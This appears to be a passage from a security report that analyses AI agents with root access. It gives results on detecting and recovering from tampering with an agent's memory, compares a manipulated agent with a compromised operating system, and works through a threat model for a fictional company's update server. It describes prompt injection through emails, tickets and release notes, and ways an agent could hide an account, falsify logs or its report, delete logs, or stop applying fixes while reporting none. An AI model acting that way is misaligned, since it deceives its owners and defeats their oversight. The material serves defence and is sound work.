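In 35 of the 55 attack runs, hostile text in a message, a file or a tool's output led the model to write something malicious that remained afterwards. In the other 20, the team made changes directly under the agent's account, such as deleting a file or altering its permissions. The study assumes the manipulation succeeds, so these numbers don't measure how often an injection works.

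### Results for prevention, detection and recovery

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* tested five ways to prevent six operations on one memory file: overwriting it, adding to it, emptying it, replacing it with another file, deleting it, and resetting its permissions before overwriting it.

| Protection | Operations blocked | Operations that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file that the agent owns | 3 of 6 | Replacing, deleting, resetting permissions |
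| Read-only file that root owns | 4 of 6 | Replacing, deleting |
| Immutable mark on the file | 6 of 6 | None |
| AppArmor | 6 of 6 | None |
| Landlock (a sandbox that a program can apply to itself) | 6 of 6 | None |

The read-only files failed because the agent could still write to their folder. The last three protections blocked everything, including an update the operator had approved. An owner could use them for standing instructions the agent should never change, but not for a memory file it needs every night.

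The team compared nine detection methods. Some could judge only a subset of the attacks, either because they needed a write of measurable size or because their analysis failed.

| Method | What it looks for | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to self-state files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
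| UNICORN | Unusual relations between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Pooled statistics | Unusual size or timing of writes | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| Separate statistics for each kind of work | The same | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Logistic regression | Learned combinations of size, timing and similar features | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART (a decision tree) | The same | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
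| FIGS (a sum of small trees) | The same | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE's 32 false alarms came from the 32 runs in which the agent legitimately changed its self-state, so AIDE detected changes rather than attacks. STIDE caught every attack but also flagged nearly every clean run. CART detected 15 of all 55 attacks, or 27%, and looks much better only if the attacks it couldn't judge are excluded.

At AIDE's rate, an agent working 30 nights a month would set off about 16 false alarms. The update agent would probably set off more, because it most resembles the operations agent, which changed two self-state items in its median session. CART's rate would mean one or two false alarms a month, but the owner would miss most attacks. These rates are rough because the 60 clean runs came from only 20 scenarios. The 95% interval for AIDE's false alarm rate is 33% to 73%.

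Missing records didn't cause the poor results. In 21 attacks and 21 matching clean runs, the team could always identify which file had changed and trace the change to the agent. In 13 of each, the team could also use the records to check whether the agent had read a particular file before writing. The team found such a read in 12 of the attacks and all 13 clean runs, so this didn't distinguish attacks from clean runs either. Such records would help an owner reconstruct an attack discovered in some other way.

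Recovery depended on which account controlled the backups. When the attack also tried to destroy the backups, those protected by a separate account survived, while those under the agent's own account did not. In eight more attacks, the protected backups restored every file exactly.

The owner still has to choose which backup to restore, because a recent one may contain the attacker's line and an older one lacks whatever the agent has legitimately learned since. The average session changed 0.15 self-state items for the coding agent and 2.09 for the operations agent, so the owner would lose more by rolling back the operations agent.

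The paper suggests handling changes to self-state as a separate step, for example by sending them through a trusted program that decides which ones to accept. On the update server, this privileged helper for memory could accept routine notes about completed updates but hold any change to download sources or standing instructions until the owner had reviewed it. The team didn't build or test such a program, and it would share a difficulty with any other policy, since someone has to decide which changes count as routine.

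### What changes if the agent has root

The study's defences ran under a separate account, which wouldn't protect them from an agent with root on the same machine. Several of the results wouldn't hold for such an agent.

Most of the prevention results would not hold if the agent had root. Root can write to a read-only file and remove a file's immutable flag. It can also disable an AppArmor policy unless that policy confines the agent and blocks it from doing so. A process can't lift Landlock's restrictions from itself, even as root, but a root agent might get a privileged service outside the sandbox to make a change that Landlock blocks.

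The detection rates depend on complete records. An agent with root could interfere with those records, so the rates would no longer be accurate in an attack.

The local backups would lose their protection too, so recovery would depend on copies held off the host.

The false alarms don't depend on an attacker, so they remain whether or not the agent has root. Root also makes no difference to the two lines about mirrors, which look identical to these defences whichever account writes them. Without root, the agent that trusted the wrong mirror could only ask the helper to install from it, and the helper takes its download source from a file the agent can't change. With root, the agent could change that file and install whatever the attacker's mirror supplied.

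## Where the comparison with a compromised operating system holds and fails

An attacker has compromised an operating system once they control its kernel. They can then read every program's files and memory. They can also give every program false information about the machine, because programs get that information from the kernel. For example, when a monitoring tool requests the list of running programs, the kernel can leave one out.

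An agent with root can do much of what a compromised operating system can, though by cruder means. It can read other programs' data, replace the tool that lists running programs and edit the logs. If the machine lets root load any code into the kernel, a manipulated agent can load the attacker's code and so compromise the operating system itself.

An agent may be able to control what the owner sees more easily than a hostile kernel can. To hide an extra administrator account on an update server, the kernel would have to give consistent false answers to every program that might notice the account. If the owner relies on a morning report from the agent to learn what it did overnight, the agent could hide the account by leaving it out of the report. An owner who also checked the list of accounts would find it, unless the agent had altered the tool that displays the list.

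### Signal's case against agents in the operating system

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has made the best-known version of this comparison. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. At a UN conference in Geneva in July 2025, Whittaker described an agent that books a restaurant and tells the user's friends about it. The agent would need access to the user's calendar, credit card, browser, contacts and messages, which she called "kind of Unix root level access", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025). She added that she was using "root" colloquially, since not all such agents technically have it.

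Because a message has to be readable on the devices at both ends, Whittaker argues, Signal can promise privacy there only if the operating system keeps other programs away from Signal's data. An agent built into the operating system has permission to read data across applications, so anyone who manipulates the agent can read the messages without breaking the encryption. She calls this breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between applications and the operating system. She told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, that such access "nullifies our reason for being".

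Whittaker largely accepts the reply that the operating system always had this power. In a 2024 post about reported weaknesses in Signal's desktop program, she wrote that no app can fully protect against an attacker who already has full access to the device. In December 2025 she told an audience of hackers that application developers "have no choice but to trust the OS", according to Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, a transcript of the talk. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* similarly notes that the recipient of a message could always take a screenshot and store it anywhere.

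Whittaker answers that operating systems used to leave this power mostly unused. The talk's abstract, in Thinkst's *AI Agent, AI Spy*, describes them as "largely neutral enforcers of user agency" until now. Her colleague Udbhav Tiwari used Microsoft's Recall as the main example of the change. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and turns it into searchable text, so a Signal message shown on screen ends up in a database outside Signal. Microsoft withdrew the feature after protests in 2024 and brought back a revised version in 2025. Users must now opt in and sign in with biometrics, and an enclave protects the database. Tiwari said malware could still extract the data once the user had logged in.

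Signal responded by setting a flag that Windows provides to stop people from recording films, which makes Signal's window appear blank in screenshots. Applications otherwise have "essentially no control" over what Recall captures (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*). The flag can interfere with screen readers for blind users.

The flag works only because Windows honours it. A compromised operating system would ignore it, which is a real difference between a hostile system and an intrusive feature. The flag's dependence on Windows also explains why Whittaker addresses her demands to operating system makers. She wants them to keep agents out of an application unless its developer has opted in, and to show users a plain record of what an agent reads and sends.

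Operating systems already had the power that root access gives an agent, but an outsider used to need a software flaw, a stolen password or a malicious program to turn that power against the user. With an agent, an email may be enough. The agent also gathers data from many applications in one place, often on another company's servers.

Whittaker overstated the problem at Davos in 2026 when, according to Slashdot, she said that "our encryption no longer matters" if an attacker can hijack the agent's context. Encryption would still prevent network operators and Signal's own servers from reading messages in transit. Her argument is strongest for an agent that has root on a personal computer, because it can read Signal's files whether or not anyone intended it to.

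### Seven properties compared

An AI agent and a compromised operating system differ in ways that affect what a defender can do. "Attacker" in the last column marks a difference that makes the agent harder to defend against than the operating system.

| Property | Compromised operating system | Agent with root | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Controls the kernel | Acts through the kernel until it alters it | Defender, for a time |
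| Intent | Serves the attacker throughout | Serves the attacker only after certain inputs | Both |
| Location | Runs on the machine | The model often runs elsewhere | Mostly the defender |
| Verification | A hash identifies code that people can analyse | A hash identifies weights whose behaviour nobody can fully predict | Attacker |
| Entry | Needs a flaw, a password or a malicious program | Needs only text | Attacker |
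| Reach | The attacker must find credentials and use them | The agent already has working access to other services | Attacker |
| Recovery | Reinstalling and repairing the flaw restores the machine | Reinstalling leaves the agent open to the same manipulation | Mostly the attacker |

### Position and intent

An intact kernel can accurately record what the agent does through it, such as opening the customer database, whereas a compromised kernel could falsify that record. The defender loses this advantage once the agent loads hostile code into the kernel or restarts the server with a different kernel.

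An attacker can imitate some effects of a compromised kernel without modifying it. Pirch and colleagues describe a malicious skill that changes the PATH variable, which tells the shell where to look for programs. When the model calls a trusted tool by its usual name, the runtime starts the attacker's version. They compare this to tampering with the table an operating system uses to find its system calls. An owner who monitored only the kernel would miss the substitution.

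Intent complicates the comparison. An attacker controls kernel malware the whole time, even if it stays quiet for months, whereas a manipulable agent works for its owner until it reads malicious text. This helps the defender because most of the agent's work remains useful and the owner can reduce the danger by limiting what it reads.

Manipulating an agent may also leave little evidence, which helps the attacker. An investigator who removes the disk from a compromised machine may find the malware on it, but a malicious instruction may have existed only in one conversation. Replaying that conversation may not show what happened either. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different outputs because the model samples its answers at random.

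An agent can also cause harm while doing its job, even when nobody is hostile. The cryptographer Matthew Green gives an example in Cryptography Engineering's *Apple’s Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026). An agent planning a business dinner has read the user's messages, which mention one guest's allergy and his affair. To find a restaurant, it might send a long list of facts about the guests, possibly including the affair, to a more powerful public model.

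A reader disputed one premise of this example, commenting that Siri's agents reportedly can't reach the public internet. If so, Apple has avoided this leak by limiting the agents' connections. Looking only for signs of an attacker would not have prevented it.

### Location and verification

A remote model gives the defender a record that root on the host can't alter. The runtime sends the model everything it needs to choose the next command, so the provider may have a copy of the malicious release note and of the command that followed. The provider can also cut the agent off by refusing to answer its requests, whereas a compromised kernel needs no outside service to keep working.

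The provider may delete this record quickly or decline to share it. The record shows what the runtime sent, which may differ from what happened on the server. If an attacker has replaced the runtime, the tool outputs in the record may be false. If the model ran locally, there would be no outside record, and root could alter the local copy.

The remote model also creates a privacy problem, because the agent sends private data off the machine. In March 2025, Whittaker said an agent's data was "almost certainly being sent to a cloud server", according to TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is meant to solve this by processing the data on protected hardware and then deleting it, so that even Apple can't see it. Green thinks this probably protects the data from the provider. But a provider that can't see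 or keep the conversation can't give the owner a log of it, so stronger privacy removes some of the defender's advantage.

Measured boot can record a hash of an operating system, which the owner can compare with an approved value. A match shows that the machine started the approved version, but not that the code has no flaws. People can examine that version before approving it by reading and testing the code and, for a few small kernels, proving that it follows its specification.

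A hash of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, identifies the model as precisely as a hash identifies an operating system, so it can reveal that someone has swapped in a different model. It gives much less assurance about behaviour, because nobody can work out from the weights how the model will respond to every possible text. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy.

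Suppose an update agent runs the same weights, runtime and standing instructions on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday it installs a security fix. On Tuesday it reads a malicious release note and creates an administrator account. The hashes of the weights, runtime and instructions match their approved values on both days. The owner could hash the release notes too, but new notes have no approved hash to compare with.

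Standing instructions are easier to check because they rarely change. Green thinks a helpful agent, an advertising bot and a government spy differ mainly in their prompting, perhaps with a little extra training. A defender who checked only the weights could therefore miss the difference.

### Entry

The difference in how the attacker gets in helps the attacker most. In an attack called EchoLeak, which Tiwari described in the December 2025 talk, the attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions. The victim didn't need to open it. When the victim later asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise unread mail, Copilot retrieved the instructions, which could make it send private data to the attacker.

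Such text can also spread. Tiwari mentioned Morris II, a demonstration in which the malicious prompt includes an instruction to pass itself on, so it moves from one email account to the next. Worms that attack operating systems also spread, but they need code that exploits a flaw in each system they reach.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare prompt injection to dynamic code loading, in which a program brings in new code while it runs. A defender can't simply block all text that changes what the agent does, because the agent needs some of it. A tool's documentation has to influence the agent, or the agent couldn't learn to use the tool. Legitimate release notes might tell administrators to convert a settings file before installing the new version.

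Two research designs, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce the influence of text the agent reads later. The agent first writes a program for the whole task, and ordinary program analysis can then check what the program does and where its data goes. For the update server, the program might fetch the release notes, install the new version and restart the web server. A sentence in the notes about a "support" account would not add a step. The agent is also less flexible, because the instruction about the settings file would not add a step either. The approach also needs tools with clear meanings, such as "install this package", because analysis can establish very little about what a tool that runs any command will do.

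### Reach and recovery

Someone who controls an operating system can steal the passwords and keys stored on it, so in principle they can reach the same outside services as an agent running on it. The agent has a practical advantage because it already has working connections and may know what each account is for. Its requests also come from the expected machine, which makes them harder to distinguish from normal use.

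The agent needs some of this reach to be useful. Green compares an agent that can only process private data to an assistant locked in a windowless room without a phone. The data is safe, but the assistant can't book a table. OpenAI accepts this trade-off in an optional "lockdown mode", which stops ChatGPT from searching the web because a search might leak sensitive information.

Defenders who set up the agent's access themselves can list its accounts and limit each one, whereas they may not know which credentials an intruder has found on a compromised machine. If the agent has root, the list must also include every credential stored on the machine for other purposes.

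To recover from a compromised operating system, administrators normally reinstall it from a trusted copy and repair the flaw that let the attacker in. This doesn't recover stolen data, and malware in the firmware may survive it, but the attacker usually can't get in the same way again.

If the owner reinstalls the update agent, the same model will read the same sources of text, and no available patch ends prompt injection. The emails the agent sent, the code it published and the changes it made in other companies' systems also remain. Each outside service needs its own investigation, and some actions cannot be undone.

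A compromised agent is much easier to clean up than a compromised operating system if the injection reached only the current conversation and the agent saved nothing and took no harmful action. Ending the conversation then removes the injection. It can be hard to confirm that nothing was saved, because agents shorten long conversations and save what seems worth keeping. Pirch and colleagues warn that this process can move malicious text into the agent's permanent memory.

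### Repeated exposure

An agent that resists nearly every attack may still be likely to fail eventually. Suppose each hostile document has a 1% chance of redirecting the agent, and the agent reads 200 such documents. The chance of resisting any one of them is 0.99. If the results are independent, the chance of resisting all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success for the attacker is therefore

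*1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87*

or about 87%. The same formula gives the other figures below.

| Chance per hostile document | After 50 documents | After 200 documents | After 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 87% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

Making a model ten times as resistant to attack greatly reduces the risk to an owner who receives 200 hostile documents, but an attacker who can send five times as many can undo much of that reduction.

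Whittaker used the same arithmetic for ordinary mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a 30-step task without an error only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). This assumes that one mistake ruins the task. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better.

Attacks are probably not independent either. If an attacker sends the same email 200 times, the agent may respond in nearly the same way each time. Attacks that use one technique may also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is susceptible to a technique. If it is, each document using that technique works 10% of the time; otherwise, none work. The average success rate per document is still 1%, and 200 attempts still produce two successes on average. But the chance of at least one success is only about 10%, because the successes all fall in the cases where the model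 is susceptible.

The risk can also be higher than the formula gives. Attackers can learn from failures, and Christodorescu and colleagues note that attackers can use search and optimisation to find text that looks harmless but still breaks a policy. An attacker with access to the same model could test thousands of versions privately and send the owner only one that worked. The average success rate over all the versions would then be irrelevant. A successful attack that alters the agent's memory could also make the next one easier.

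Correlated failures are especially serious when many people use the same model. If 1,000 servers each face an independent 1% risk, about ten will fail. If they all fail on the same text, there may be a 1% chance of losing all 1,000 at once. The expected number of failures is the same, but a plan that assumes only a few servers will fail at a time won't cover the second case.

These doubts mean that 87% shouldn't be read as a forecast, but they don't justify a design that depends on the agent never failing. Planning for full compromise is right when attackers can try repeatedly with little effort, when their best attack is unknown, and when one success could cause harm that the owner can't reverse. An agent with root on the customer database server meets all three conditions. It meets the third because the owner can't retrieve a copied database.

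The success rate matters more when the owner can reverse the harm. If a manipulated agent could only restart the web server at the wrong time, reducing such incidents from one a month to one every ten months might be enough protection.

### The model as an untrusted user

Pirch and colleagues prefer to compare the model to a user of an operating system. In this comparison, the runtime is the kernel, tools are system calls, and the model's context is memory. An operating system has to stay secure even if a user falls for a phishing email, so the runtime should enforce its rules whatever the model outputs.

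The comparison is a good guide for designing an agent. Running both the runtime and the model's commands as root is like giving an untrusted user an account that can rewrite the kernel, because a command can change the runtime that was supposed to restrict it.

The comparison fits existing agents less well. An operating system gives each program its own memory, so programs combined in a script receive only the results explicitly passed between them. Pirch and colleagues studied agents that put the output of every tool into one shared context, where text from a web page can influence how the agent uses the shell. They suggest giving each tool call only the data it needs and labelling each piece of text with its source.

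A program's code determines what it does, but a skill mostly describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the tool calls at run time. The same skill may lead to different calls in different conversations, so an owner who has reviewed a skill knows less about its effects than someone who has reviewed a program.

### The model as a kernel

The AIOS work, which researchers at Rutgers University began in 2023, started from a different comparison, with the language model as the kernel, its context window as memory and agents as applications. In the system they later built, ordinary software schedules requests, manages memory and controls access to tools, while the model acts more like a processor. This is a sensible way to allocate resources among many agents that share a model.

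The original comparison is a dangerous guide to security. A kernel has to enforce its rules every time, because everything above it depends on that. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine memory protection built on a hardware setting that works only some of the time. A model that decides which actions to allow has the same weakness, and an attacker can influence its decisions by sending it text. Such a model also fails Anderson's requirement that people be able to test the enforcement mechanism completely.

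They suggest checking the model's decisions against facts from outside it. One system they cite, SkillFence, corrects a voice assistant's misunderstandings by consulting the user's browsing history and installed apps. On the update server, ordinary software could similarly compare a requested package with the list of installed ones. Even so, they think building provable defences on a model may be impossible.

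The kernel comparison is still useful for describing how some owners have set up their machines. If an agent has root and nobody checks its commands, the security of the whole machine depends on the model's decisions as it does on the kernel, even though the model is less reliable.

### The model as a system administrator

In an organisation, the agent's position most closely resembles that of a human administrator with root. Both have authorised access, and both make mistakes and can fall for a convincing message. Green makes the same comparison with a personal assistant, arguing that once the assistant can contact the outside world, the safety of the data depends on its discretion and judgement.

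Organisations have long had to guard against administrators who are dishonest, careless or deceived, and many of their safeguards also apply to AI agents. They separate duties, so that the person who changes a system can't also approve the change or edit the record of it. They remove access when someone changes jobs. They require two people to approve the most dangerous actions.

Suppose the update agent wants to delete old backups to make room for new ones. With two-person approval, the request could go as follows.

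1. The agent sends the exact deletion request to the backup server, which the agent can't administer.
2. The backup server shows a person which backups the request would delete and which would remain. It gets this information from its own records, so a misleading explanation from the agent can't change it.
3. The person approves that particular request, and the approval expires after an hour.
4. The backup server carries out the request once and refuses any altered version.

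The reviewer has to be independent of the agent. If each of 200 hostile documents has a 1% chance of producing a harmful request, the chance of harm over all 200 is 87% without a reviewer. An independent reviewer who wrongly approves 1% of harmful requests reduces the chance per document to 0.01% and the chance over all 200 to about 2%. If the reviewer is another copy of the same model and reads the same hostile text, it may make the same mistake every time, leaving the chance at 87%. A person who approves every request without reading it also leaves the chance at 87%.

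Other insider-threat practices carry over less well. Companies check references and rely on the threat of dismissal or prison, but neither threat deters a model. A reference also loses value when the provider updates the model, because it describes the earlier version. And while a dishonest administrator may take weeks to copy a company's data without attracting attention, an agent can issue hundreds of commands before anyone reads the first alert.

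Two-person approval also fails if the agent can carry out the action without asking. With root on the update server, it could delete any backup stored there. The owner can enforce approval only for actions that depend on something the agent doesn't control, such as a separate backup server or, if the agent runs without root, a privileged helper it has to use.

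## A worked threat model for a server maintenance agent

In this example, the update server belongs to a fictional company of twelve people that sells bicycle parts online. At 02:00 each night, the server's agent reads the error logs and recent support tickets to find problems, then installs new software versions. It runs under an account called *updater*, which can use sudo to become root without a password. All figures about the company, its systems and its losses are illustrative.

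### Assets

The customer database matters most because it holds the names, addresses and order histories of 40,000 customers, and the company can't retrieve a stolen copy. The company also needs the website, which brings in about 50 orders a day, and logs of what happened on the server. At 01:00 each night, the hosting company's hypervisor copies the whole disk to a backup server that the web server can't access. The backup server keeps the last seven copies, and an administrator saves one copy a month to a disconnected disk.

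The web server stores eight credentials:

- the password for the customer database;
- a key for the payment service, which can issue refunds;
- a key for the email service, which can send mail in the company's name;
- the website's private key, which would help an impostor pose as the site;
- a login key for the office file server;
- a token that can read the past week's support tickets, about 200 of them, without customers' names or contact details;
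- a key for the model provider;
- a key that can add records to a separate log server but not change or delete them.

An owner might easily leave API keys, SSH keys and logged-in sessions off a list of assets. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to count them as part of an agent's potential blast radius, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

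### Who can write what the agent reads

| Text | Who can write it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Anyone | The contact form on the website |
| Error logs | Anyone, in part | A web browser |
| Release notes | The software's developers | Publishing rights, which an attacker could steal |
| Output of commands | The developers of the installed software | A version that the server has installed |
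| The agent's memory | The agent, under the influence of anything above | A successful injection on an earlier night |
| Standing instructions | The two administrators, and the agent once it uses root | An administrator's login or root |

Visitors may be able to put text in the error logs, which may look trustworthy because the company's own server writes them. When a visitor requests a page that doesn't exist, the server may record the requested address, which can include a sentence addressed to AI agents.

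Employees can also misuse the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a similar agent that installs security patches and has broad rights to change files. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion no matter who asks. Any of the company's twelve employees could make a similar request in a support ticket.

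### Rights and trusted components

Since sudo requires no password, the agent can run any command as root and use all eight credentials. It can also connect to any address on the internet. A firewall outside the server records each connection's destination and size but blocks nothing.

The company trusts the hosting provider's hardware and hypervisor, the external firewall, the backup server, the log server and the signatures on software packages. It does not assume that the language model will resist manipulation, or that the runtime, kernel and local logs will stay intact after a prompt injection, because the agent could then alter all three. The same assumptions apply whether the agent makes a mistake, falls under someone else's control or exceeds its task.

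### Worst outcomes, detection and recovery

| Worst outcome | How the company would find out | How it would recover | Illustrative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the customer database to an attacker | The outside firewall records an unusually large upload | It can only warn 40,000 customers | No full recovery |
| The agent wipes the server or breaks its startup | An outside service reports that the website is down | Restore the 01:00 copy | 4 hours |
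| The agent creates a hidden administrator account | Each week, another machine compares a disk copy with a clean installation | Restore an older copy and replace all eight credentials | 8 hours |
| The agent issues false refunds | The payment company's daily statement | Ask for the money back | Weeks, if ever |
| The agent stops installing security fixes and reports that there are none | Another machine checks the installed versions | Install the missing fixes | 1 hour |

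The last outcome can happen without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts.

Detection is weakest for the hidden account. The weekly comparison would normally find it while an unaffected nightly copy still exists. If someone skips a comparison, all seven nightly copies may contain the account, and the company would have to restore from the monthly disk.

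The recovery times are guesses until someone has tried a restore. OpenAI recommends running drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised tool and an attempt to transfer sensitive data.

### Reach and blast radius

That advice comes from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents. OpenAI sells such agents, but the guide's method for assessing them works for any product. The method uses three measures alongside ordinary threat modelling.

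The *reachable surface* is what the agent can read, what it can do and where it can send data. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with the security controls in place. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

OpenAI gives five groups of questions for working these out. For the agent with passwordless sudo, the company would answer them as follows.

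1. *What can the agent read, change or cause?* It can read and change nearly everything on the server, send email as the company and issue refunds.
2. *Which systems, credentials and destinations can it reach?* It can use eight credentials and alter four systems, namely the web server, the office file server, the payment service and the email service. It can send data anywhere.
3. *Which outcomes are irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect?* Disclosure of the customer database is irreversible and probably regulated. A hidden account is hard to detect.
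4. *Which low-trust text can influence its plan?* Support tickets and error logs can, and anyone on the internet can write to both.
5. *What independent boundary limits the damage if the agent is mistaken or manipulated?* None does on the server itself. The backup server and the log server protect their own contents.

The company should count a control as reducing the blast radius only if the agent can't remove it. A rule in the runtime's policy file against opening the customer database doesn't count, because the agent can edit the file as root. At worst, the agent copies the database to an attacker and then deletes it before an employee arrives at 08:00.

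An approval step reduces these measures only for the action it covers. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. The approval limits what the agent can send as a reply, but the agent has still read sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another route.

OpenAI also says that having a credential does not give an agent permission to do everything the credential allows. Its guide describes an agent that handles invoices and renews a lapsing subscription so that it can keep working. The payment is within the agent's limits, but nobody assigned it to sign contracts. The company's payment key is a clearer case because the website needs it for refunds, while the maintenance agent has no use for it.

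The method measures what could happen, not how likely it is. The company can therefore use it to compare deployments without estimating how often an unknown attacker's ticket would succeed.

### Checking the threat model against government guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The current setup fails this basic advice because it gives the agent passwordless root access alongside a customer database.

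They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, which the draft above omits. An ordinary scheduled program could install updates without a language model. The agent is useful mainly for reading logs and tickets and working out what went wrong, and that work doesn't require root.

NIST contributes mainly its work on zero trust, in which systems check each access request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Both the Australian Signals Directorate and OpenAI refer readers to NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*. The agencies apply the idea to agents by asking for a central decision on every request. They warn that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. The company's sudo rule is worse in this respect because it approves every future command in advance.

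The guidance also exposes more specific gaps in the draft:

- **Approval.** The agencies want a person to approve actions where errors are costly, such as system resets, connections to outside networks and the deletion of critical records. Requests to delete logs should wait for human review. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.
- **Expiry.** The agencies recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. The ticket token and the model key could work only between 02:00 and 04:00.
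- **Ownership.** The draft doesn't name anyone responsible for the agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC wants named responsibility for agents' operations, real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene in higher-risk activity.
- **Stopping.** The draft covers recovery but not how to halt an agent that is doing damage. The NCSC says organisations must be able to do this immediately, if necessary by cutting off the network and the connection to the model.

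Nobody at the company is awake at 02:00, so the last two gaps are hard to close. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to containment steps that people have approved in advance. The company could set the outside firewall to cut off the server if it uploads more than, say, 20 megabytes to an unfamiliar address, and leave everything else to an administrator. The company would also have to cancel the agent's credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave an issued token valid, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

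In August 2026, the NCSC published interim advice on agentic AI while still preparing formal guidance, and reports differ on when it recommends sandboxing. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk deployments, whereas Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that organisations should always use one. Either version calls for a sandbox here, because an agent beside a customer database is high-risk. Even an agent without root should therefore run under an AppArmor policy or similar restriction.

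The agencies call for reversibility and tested recovery plans but give no specific advice on who should be able to write to backups, so the company could follow their checklist and still lose every copy.

### Three deployments compared

The company could keep the agent as it is, move it to a disposable guest or take away its root rights.

The agent has root in the guest, which contains a copy of the website's software without customer data. It receives the error logs each night, tests new versions and recommends which to install. An employee installs them on the real server in the morning. The guest holds the ticket token, the model key and a key for adding records to the log server.

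With a privileged helper, the agent runs on the real server as *updater*, but the company removes its sudo rights. The helper updates listed packages and restarts the web server at most twice a night. The agent can read the ticket token and the model key, and a separate account sends the logs. In both alternatives, firewall rules that the agent can't change limit its connections to the few addresses it needs.

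The table gives the worst case for each deployment if the company notices the problem at 08:00. The four kinds of record are the agent's transcript, the system log on the agent's machine, the copies on the log server, and the outside firewall's list of connections. All figures are illustrative.

| | Root on the server | Root in a disposable guest | Restricted account with a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
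| Credentials reachable | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Systems alterable | 4 | 1 (the guest) | 1 (the server, through the helper's actions) |
| Customer data exposed | 40,000 customer records and 200 tickets | 200 tickets | 200 tickets |
| Kinds of record that survive | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Recorded orders lost on restoring | 7 hours' worth | None | None |
| Staff hours to restore | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Routine staff time | None | About 5 hours a month | None |
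| Maximum completed effect | Copying and deleting the customer database | Disclosing tickets and giving bad advice | Disclosing tickets, delaying fixes and taking the site offline |

The seven hours of lost orders run from the 01:00 backup to 08:00. The staff hours come from a simple formula:

*hours = repair + 0.5 × credentials + 2 × outside systems*

The company allows half an hour to replace each credential and two hours to check each outside system the agent could have altered. A full restore of the server takes four hours, replacing the guest takes half an hour, and undoing a bad update takes two hours.

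- Root on the server: 4 + 0.5 × 8 + 2 × 3 = 14 hours
- Root in a guest: 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 2 hours
- Restricted account with a helper: 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 3 hours

None of these totals includes legal work or letters to customers, which would add most to the cost of root on the server.

The surviving records also differ in reliability. An agent with root on the server or in the guest can falsify both the transcript and the system log, and anything that reaches the log server after the takeover may be false. If the agent uses the helper instead, only the transcript is at risk. If the guest is compromised, the real server's own logs remain intact.

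The guest arrangement does the least damage when something goes wrong, but it takes staff time every working day, and a security fix released on Friday night may wait until Monday. The NCSC's recent advice on automating cyber defence favours this kind of arrangement. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the lowest-risk tasks to automate are often those that advise a person rather than change a system directly.

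The company could sensibly start with the guest and move to the helper once it has seen how good the agent's recommendations are. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing access and autonomy gradually in this way. Neither alternative requires root on the real server, so the company has little reason to keep the present arrangement.

### When an assumption fails

Suppose an administrator stores a login for the backup server on the web server, in a file that only root can read, to make restores quicker. The login can change and delete backups. With root on the web server, the agent can now reach nine credentials and alter five systems. A manipulated agent could delete all seven nightly backups along with the database.

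The company would have to restore from the monthly disk, which might be 30 days old. At 50 orders a day, 1,500 orders would be missing. If an employee needed four minutes to re-enter each one from the payment company's records, that would take 100 hours. The extra credential and the extra system to check would add another 2.5 hours, so the total would rise from 14 hours to 116.5.

The same mistake doesn't change the worst case for the other two deployments, because the guest doesn't contain the login and *updater* can't read the file. Those worst-case figures depend on other assumptions, however.

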